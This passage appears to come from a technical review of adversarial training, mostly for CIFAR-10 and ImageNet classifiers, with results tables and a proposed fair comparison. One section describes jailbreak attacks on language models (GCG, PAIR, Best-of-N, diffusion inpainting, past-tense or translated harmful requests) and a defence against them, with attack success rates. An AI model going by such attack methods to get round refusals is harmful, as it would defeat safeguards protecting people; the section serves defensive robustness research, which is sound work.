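| Data filtering | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million generated images, modified KL loss | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

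Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 14 to 18 points lower when the attack pooled its budget than under the ordinary attack. Fine-tuning recovered 1 to 10 of those points. Clean accuracy fell for every network, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Accuracy under the ordinary attack rose for the two networks trained without extra images and fell for the other three, perhaps because fine-tuning used none of the extra images that had made them robust.

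The results depended heavily on the settings. For the TRADES network, retraining only the last layer lowered accuracy under the pooled attack in all four configurations, while adjusting all layers raised it in all four. For the two networks trained on generated images, retraining the last layer worked best. Adjusting all layers at the higher learning rate reduced one of these networks' clean accuracy from 92.16% to as low as 57.68%.

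The evaluation used only 20-step attacks, and the pooled attack was nearly the same as the one the networks had just trained against. AutoAttack would have been a better check on the ordinary robust accuracies. A control group that continued with TRADES for 20 epochs would also have helped, because without one it's unclear how much of the two- to three-point gain under the ordinary attack came from the pooled budget.

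### A large multiplier and a weak attacker

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) works with the penalised form and squared Euclidean distance, where the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\ L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

for each image. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and $\lambda>K/2$, the penalty bends downwards more than the loss can bend upwards. The expression then has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. Sinha and co-authors based their guarantees on this condition.

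Unfortunately, the same condition weakens the attack. At the peak, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{x'}L\rVert_2}{2\lambda}<\frac{\lVert\nabla_{x'}L\rVert_2}{K}$$

If the gradient's norm is 1 and $K$ is 100, the attacker moves the image by less than 0.01. Neural networks can have very large values of $K$, which are also hard to compute. As $\lambda$ grows, the perturbations shrink towards zero and the training loss approaches the ordinary loss on clean images. A useful attacker needs a much smaller $\lambda$, but the problem then has many local maxima and no guarantee.

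To improve the search in that case, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* uses the fact that, in the best attack, exchanging two perturbed points between their starting points can't shorten the total squared distance. If it did, the exchange would give a better attack, because it would reduce the attacker's penalty while keeping the same set of perturbed points and therefore the same total loss. With fixed labels, this applies only to exchanges within a class. In one example, separate gradient searches from $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ ended at $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The total squared distance is 36.6, but exchanging the end points lowers it to 28.0.

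One of the two new attacks alternates between running gradient ascent on a whole batch and reassigning each image to the perturbed point in the batch that suits it best. The other trains a network to produce the perturbations, built so that the map from clean to perturbed images is the gradient of a convex function. With such a map, exchanging perturbed images among the clean ones cannot shorten the total distance.

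The CIFAR-10 results below are accuracies (%). PGD and AutoAttack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. "New photographs" refers to CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, and "corrupted" refers to images with noise, blur or similar damage.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | New photographs | Corrupted | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | – |
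| Min-max | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Penalised, separate searches | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Penalised, shared searches | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| Penalised, convex map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

The convex map raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.5 points over min-max training, and clean accuracy also rose. The small gap between PGD and AutoAttack is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking, contrary to the paper's claim. Penalising distance didn't help on its own, since the version with separate searches did slightly worse than min-max training and took twice as long. Ordinary training was still the most accurate on new photographs, by more than four points.

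The evidence for the gain is more convincing than the explanation for it. CIFAR-10 photographs typically lie about 17 apart in Euclidean distance, so if the training perturbations were anywhere near 0.5 in size, exchanging them could hardly ever shorten the total distance. The measured waste was only about 0.0008 for both min-max training and separate searches. Shared searches may have done better mainly because they took more gradient steps, which would fit their longer running time. Running the separate searches for as long as the shared ones would test this. The convex map may also have helped by producing smoother perturbations that generalise across images.

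### Guarantees from finite samples

A network trained against the worst distribution near its training data could still do badly near the true distribution. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound this difference. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any network in a given class can achieve around the true distribution, and let $V_n$ be the same quantity around $n$ training examples. If the loss always lies between 0 and $b$, then for any $t>0$

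$$\Pr\big[V-V_n\ge 2D_n+t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2/b^2}$$

and the same bound holds for $V_n-V$. $D_n$ measures how flexible the class of networks is.

With 50,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the chance of exceeding $2D_n$ by 0.01 is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, so the bound depends mainly on $D_n$. Under suitable assumptions, $D_n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but for a large network and a realistic dataset it may be too large for the bound to be useful, like the sampling term in the domain-adaptation bound.

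Earlier guarantees covered only Wasserstein distances. Birrell and Shen's also cover the softened limits of Bui and colleagues and the reweighting in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*. However, their bound applies to the exact worst-case loss, which an attack on a real network only approximates.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the lowest achievable adversarial risk varies from one sample to another. They prove that, for large samples, its deviations from its average follow a normal distribution. To centre the result on the true risk instead, they have to smooth the data. They also bound the number of examples needed and show that the best robust classifier for a sample converges to the best one for the whole population. For two-class problems, they prove that this classifier is unique under certain conditions. Their theory lets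 the classifier be any function, with a loss that is linear in the predicted probabilities. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the results describe the classification problem, not what a particular network will learn.

### Covering the distribution of prompts

For language models, "distributional" has acquired another meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may resist a carefully optimised attack but comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it. These are ordinary sentences that the training data did not include. They argue that a stronger attack on each training prompt wouldn't help much, because the prompts cover too little of the language people use.

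Their method, which they call Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more prompts and then attacks each of them:

1. Take a harmful response from an existing dataset.
2. Use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write 1,000 prompts that could have led to this response.
3. Keep the 16 prompts that draw the most harmful answers from the model under training. This leaves 1,600 prompts in total.
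4. Perturb the numerical embeddings of each prompt's words to make the harmful response likelier and a refusal less likely.
5. Train the model to refuse anyway, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary prompts.

There is thus a separate remedy for each of the two middle steps of the usual argument about robustness, finding the worst perturbation and averaging over examples. Hu and colleagues prove that if the robust loss is at most $M$ and the generated prompts for a harmful response are on average within total variation distance $\eta$ of the real ones, the robust loss on generated prompts is within $2M\eta$ of the loss on real prompts. But nobody can measure $\eta$ for human language, and the selection in step 3 is designed to change the distribution the theorem covers.

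The tests used two models from 2024 and 100 harmful requests from a different dataset. GCG searches for a harmful suffix with gradients, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt, and Best-of-N tries many random variations. Inpainting writes prompts with a diffusion model, as in training. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded. The last column is the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings but doesn't use the generated prompts, and MixAT adds GCG attacks to that.

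| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| | Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| | Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original model | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
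| | Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

With DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests on Llama and 18% on Qwen, compared with 77% and 75% for the best earlier method. DAT needed both its embedding perturbations and its generated prompts. Without the perturbations, Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests, and without the prompts, Inpainting succeeded on 88%.

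Almost all of the advantage comes from the Inpainting column, where the attack and the training data use the same technique. Against the other attacks on Llama, DAT was about as good as continuous adversarial training. The comparison is still meaningful because the test requests were new and Inpainting was by far the most effective attack on the older defences. But the main results don't include translated or past-tense prompts, the failures that motivated the method, so DAT still has to be tested on them. After training, both models also answered far fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

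The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. In separate runs on Llama, raising the number of prompts per harmful response from 1 to 16 lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts resulted in a 61% success rate, worse than training on one good prompt.

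## Robustness, accuracy and cost against min-max training

The feature-matching studies used different networks, attacks and baselines, so their CIFAR-10 results are easiest to judge against the min-max network from the same study and the best robust classifiers trained by other means.

### The methods in one table

All figures in the table are percentages. A budget of 0.031 counts as 8/255, since the two differ by only about 1%. The last column gives the min-max network's AutoAttack accuracy, or its PGD accuracy if the study did not use AutoAttack. A dash in the PGD column means the AutoAttack result is enough for the comparison.

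| Method | Network | Budget | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Min-max, clean | Min-max, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.63 | – | 46.28 | 86.54 | 45.77 |
| Robust Alignment | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 83.69 | – | 47.94 | 82.92 | 46.74 |
| ATDA, original test | small network | 4/255 | 84.8 | 58.1 | not reported | 83.4 | 53.0 (PGD) |
| ATDA, later test | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 76.91 | 43.27 | 40.08 | 85.10 | 51.52 |
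| AFD, Wasserstein | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 85.95 | 59.38 | 37.33 | 85.92 | 36.14 |
| Class-aware domain adaptation | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 86.55 | 71.59 | not reported | 86.28 | 48.96 (PGD) |
| Feature-adaptive adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.51 | 55.18 | 52.13 | 85.23 | 32.36 |
| DIAL with classification loss | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 89.59 | 54.31 | 49.85 | 85.10 | 51.52 |
| DIAL with TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 85.25 | 58.43 | 53.75 | 85.10 | 51.52 |
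| Sinkhorn adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 83.19 | 53.5 | 50.73 | 86.54 | 45.77 |
| Sliced transport and Jacobian penalty | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 84.01 | – | 52.57 | 86.54 | 45.77 |
| Feature scattering | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 90.0 | 70.5 | 36.64 | 85.7 | 44.9 (PGD) |

Levi and colleagues ran the later ATDA test, and Le and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing and both transport penalties. The AutoAttack figure for feature scattering is from Croce and Hein. The table has no row for the MMD with a Gaussian kernel because the image defences described earlier use it to detect or clean attacked images rather than to train the classifier's features.

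### Why the rows can't be ranked

Baseline results for min-max training vary widely, even on the same architecture. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists 44.04% under AutoAttack for the WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues. Min-max training of the same architecture gave 32.36% in Yin and colleagues' comparison, 45.77% in Le and colleagues' and 51.52% in Levi and colleagues'. This 19-point spread is larger than every gain measured with AutoAttack except that of feature-adaptive adversarial training, which is measured against the 32.36% baseline.

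Subtracting each baseline from its own row doesn't solve the problem, since a poorly trained baseline leaves more room for improvement. Part of the spread probably comes from the choice of checkpoint, because robust accuracy often falls late in min-max training. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) addresses this decline, and RobustBench lists 53.42% robust accuracy for a network from that paper, although the network is also larger.

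The comparison also depends on tuning. Bashivan and colleagues chose the learning rates for AFD with a grid search on 5,000 images held out from training. They mention no similar search for their min-max and TRADES baselines.

The PGD column is even less comparable than the AutoAttack column, because PGD results depend on the loss, the step size and the number of steps. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks with several versions of PGD. For the version that most often worked best, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. Their automatic step size lowered these averages by only about one point. They warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations, since the loss usually levels off after a few.

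ATDA is five points ahead of min-max training in the first of its two rows and eleven points behind in the second. The two tests differ in network, budget and evaluation attack, so the figures alone can't show which difference reversed the result.

### The CIFAR-10 leaders

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. The leaderboard has changed little recently. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to RobustBench's code repository as March 2025. In April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 board were from 2024.

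The leading network, a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was trained with 300 million generated images. A smaller WRN-82-8 from the same paper, trained with the same number of images, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack.

Older entries help separate the effects of network size and data. The table gives the best known robust accuracy of networks trained with generated images. The first column of results comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the second from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and the third from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

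| Network | 1 million images | 100 million images | Images from a better diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% | 67.31% (20 million) |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% | 70.69% (50 million) |

The largest network scored about 7.5 points higher than the smallest in each of the first two columns. Using a hundred times as many images added two to three points. Switching to the newer diffusion model added another four to five points with fewer images, though those networks also trained for at least 2,000 epochs. Larger networks help less and less when the data stay the same. With one million images, a WRN-106-16 scored 64.58%, only 0.4 points more than the WRN-70-16.

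Longer training alone has a smaller effect, since doubling the epochs added only 0.6 points in the diffusion-feature experiments. Huang and colleagues also question whether better image quality is the main reason generated images help, and cite earlier work that found such images easier to classify than real ones.

None of the ten highest entries is a method for matching the distributions of clean and adversarial features. Their gains come from generated data, larger or redesigned networks, combinations of networks and changes to the loss on outputs. According to Huang and colleagues, recent training recipes of this kind often use the TRADES loss, so the leading methods do compare clean and attacked images, but they compare the predicted probabilities for each pair.

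Feature scattering ranks 88th out of 99. Apart from the min-max and TRADES baselines, it is the only method from the comparison above that has an entry. DIAL with TRADES, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.75%, would rank about 62nd, and Sinkhorn adversarial training about 74th. This comparison is unfair to both methods, because neither used generated images.

A comparison without extra or generated images doesn't favour matching either. A WRN-34-10 from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) had almost the same clean accuracy (85.32%) as DIAL with TRADES on the same architecture, but its robust accuracy was four points higher, at 58.04%. A ResNet-18 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) had 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% under AutoAttack. The Wasserstein variant of AFD, also on a ResNet-18, had almost the same clean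 accuracy but was 15 points less robust. Adding matching to these stronger methods might still improve them, but the published results don't include that test.

### An operator on features that AutoAttack overrated

The second-placed entry acts on features but doesn't match distributions. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes a trained network and adds an operator that suppresses small variations of the features around their mean. On the leading network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered accuracy to 73.10%, so as far as known attacks show, the network is slightly less robust with the operator than without it.

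The same happened with another network. The operator raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases. For this reason, RobustBench invites stronger attacks and evaluations adapted to particular defences.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, which automatically builds a collection of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that fools the most additional images per extra iteration. For example, it would choose an attack that fools 10 more images in 20 iterations (0.5 per iteration) over one that fools 20 more in 100 (0.2 per iteration). On 29 of 45 leading defences, the resulting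 collections found lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation.

### The ImageNet results

On ImageNet, the large gains have also come from scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large vision transformer, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion images. The model beat the previous records for robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, 14.2 for $\ell_2$ and 12.9 for $\ell_1$. Newer networks may have since passed these results.

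*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* notes that earlier progress came partly from larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) obtained further gains by changing the training scheme and the architecture. They replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers, which also made networks more robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations not used in training. None of these gains is credited to matching feature distributions.

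### Clean accuracy

Feature matching has no consistent effect on clean accuracy. Relative to the min-max baselines in the first table, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points with DIAL and a classification loss, hardly changed with the Wasserstein variant of AFD, and fell by 3.4 points with Sinkhorn adversarial training. DIAL also lost 1.7 points under AutoAttack. That trade-off looks good compared with changing the weight in TRADES, where gaining five points of clean accuracy reduced robustness by about six points on a smaller network.

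Better training recipes offer an even better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* also has a WRN-34-10 entry on RobustBench, with 88.71% clean accuracy and 57.81% under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is eight points higher than that of DIAL with a classification loss, and its clean accuracy is only 0.9 points lower.

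With enough generated data, the loss in clean accuracy almost disappears. The leading network's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the undefended WRN-28-10 on the same leaderboard, though the leading network is much larger. Two other entries combine a robust classifier with a ResNet-152 to reach more than 95% clean accuracy and 68% to 70% robust accuracy, but they need both networks at test time.

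### Separate statistics in AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which improves clean accuracy with the opposite approach to feature matching. Xie and colleagues think adversarial training hurts clean accuracy because clean and attacked images have different distributions. They let some of the network's layers treat the two kinds of images separately, instead of making the network bring their distributions together.

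Those layers perform batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation. Suppose a feature has the values 0 and 2 on two clean images and 4 and 8 on their attacked versions. Normalised separately, each pair becomes −1 and +1. If all four values share one mean and standard deviation, they become −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52, so the clean pair is off-centre and much closer together. At test time, when all the images are clean, the layer would use statistics that don't fit them.

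AdvProp keeps one set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. All the other layers are shared. Each training step does the following:

1. Attack the batch with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation.
2. Compute the classification loss on the clean images with the main normalisation.
3. Compute the classification loss on the attacked images with the auxiliary normalisation.
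4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% more parameters to EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, and the finished classifier doesn't use them.

On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. It helped more on difficult images, raising accuracy by 7.0 points on a set of unusually hard photographs and by 4.8 points on images whose textures had been replaced. The gain on ordinary ImageNet images was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. Xie and colleagues report the best of several attack strengths for each network, which may slightly exaggerate the smaller gains.

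Min-max training, by contrast, lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%. When Xie and colleagues trained on attacked images first and then switched to clean ones, accuracy recovered to 81.5%. The same schedule gave EfficientNet-B7 84.8%, slightly more than ordinary training. So a network can learn something from attacked images that helps on clean ones, if it can also adapt to clean images.

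In a limited sense, AdvProp matches distributions too. It normalises clean and attacked images separately, so each feature has the same mean and variance on both before the layer's learned scaling. But this requires labelling which images are attacked, which is done during training. At test time, an attacked image goes through the normalisation meant for clean images, so its features may no longer match. AdvProp's results therefore support keeping the distributions separate for clean accuracy, but they are not evidence about robustness to attacks.

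### Time and memory per batch

Computing a matching loss takes very little time compared with running the classifier. The next table gives calculated, not measured, figures for 512 features stored as 32-bit numbers. The multiplication counts are for one forward computation with 128 clean and 128 attacked images.

| Loss | Multiplications | Memory, 128 images of each kind | Memory, 4,096 of each kind |
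|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with one kernel | 25 million | 0.2 MB | 0.2 GB |
| Sinkhorn divergence, 50 iterations | 30 million | 10 MB | 10 GB |
| Discriminator, three layers of 512 units | 201 million | 11 MB | 0.06 GB |

A single ResNet-18 forward pass over 128 CIFAR images takes about 71 billion multiplications, so even the discriminator adds negligible computation. The kernel and transport losses compare every image with every other, so their computation grows with the square of the batch size. The discriminator processes each image separately, so its computation grows linearly, which is an advantage on very large batches.

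Most of the Sinkhorn memory is used to store the matrices of all 50 iterations for computing gradients. This is unnecessary once the iteration has converged, because the gradient of the regularised cost with respect to the cost matrix is then the transport plan. Storing only the final matrices takes about as much memory as the MMD. The iterations must still run one after another, so they may take longer on a graphics card than expected from the number of multiplications.

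Most of the added computation comes from an extra pass through the classifier. Min-max training with seven-step PGD takes eight gradient computations per batch, all on attacked images. Matching also needs the clean features, which adds a ninth computation and about 12% more time. With a one-step attack, the extra pass raises the count from two to three, or by 50%. TRADES already processes both clean and attacked images, which probably explains why Bashivan and colleagues measured AFD as 31% slower than min-max training but only 4% slower than TRADES.

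The extra pass can also take a lot of memory. Kernel and transport losses need the features of both batches at once, so a straightforward implementation has to keep the intermediate results of 256 images instead of 128 in memory during the weight update. A discriminator can process the clean and attacked images one after the other.

The number of epochs can affect total compute more than all of this, as it did when Sinkhorn adversarial training needed twice as many. Feature scattering also trained for twice as many epochs as its min-max baseline, but its one-step attack meant it needed only about half as many gradient computations in total. Training for 2,400 epochs, as some of the leading networks did, takes far more compute than any matching loss, so if matching gave a reliable gain on top of generated data, that gain would require relatively little extra compute.

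### A fair test

To find out whether matching distributions helps, researchers would need to train several versions of one network that differ only in the feature penalty. Transport makes this easy, because a single formula covers three kinds of matching:

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

As before, $u_i$ are the clean features, $v_j$ are the adversarial features, and $\pi$ is the transport plan. Only the pairs that the plan is allowed to match would change.

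| Version | Training loss | Pairs allowed in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | classification loss on attacked images | – |
| TRADES | clean loss and output penalty | – |
| Paired | min-max loss and feature penalty | each image with its own attacked version |
| Class-conditional | min-max loss and feature penalty | any two images of the same class |
| Marginal | min-max loss and feature penalty | any two images |

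The three penalties differ in size because allowing more pairs can only lower the minimum cost, so the weight on each penalty needs its own search. TRADES needs an equally thorough search over $\beta$, and every version needs one over learning rates. Scaling all features to length 1 would stop the network from lowering a penalty by shrinking the features.

All five versions should train with the same number of attack steps, the same budget and the same total computation. Researchers should pick each version's checkpoint by its robust accuracy on validation images and report both clean and robust accuracy. They also need to repeat the runs with generated images, because gains from new losses tend to shrink there. In the results that Huang and colleagues list, a modified Kullback–Leibler loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points without generated images but by only 0.4 points with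 20 million of them.

Evaluation should start with AutoAttack and continue with attacks adapted to the feature penalty. One could first move an image's features towards those of an image from another class, then switch to a loss based on the difference between the logits. This could help where the usual loss gives a poor direction. AutoAE could also build a collection of attacks on a network trained with the penalty, since it only needs candidate attacks and some images.

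The test should also include perturbations generated on the min-max version. One defence on RobustBench builds on an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when perturbations generated on the original network were added.

Testing whether matching protects against unfamiliar attacks also requires a different kind of attack budget. The redesigned WRN-70-16 in *Robust Principles* (2023) was 0.4 points more accurate than the standard one when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, but Huang and colleagues list it as 1.1 points less accurate when the attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

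Several runs are necessary because the expected differences are small. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.13 points. The limited number of test images adds more uncertainty. If two networks differ on a tenth of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The 0.7 points that DIAL's discriminator added to TRADES would be only slightly more than two standard errors, so a gain of that size should be checked on a second dataset.
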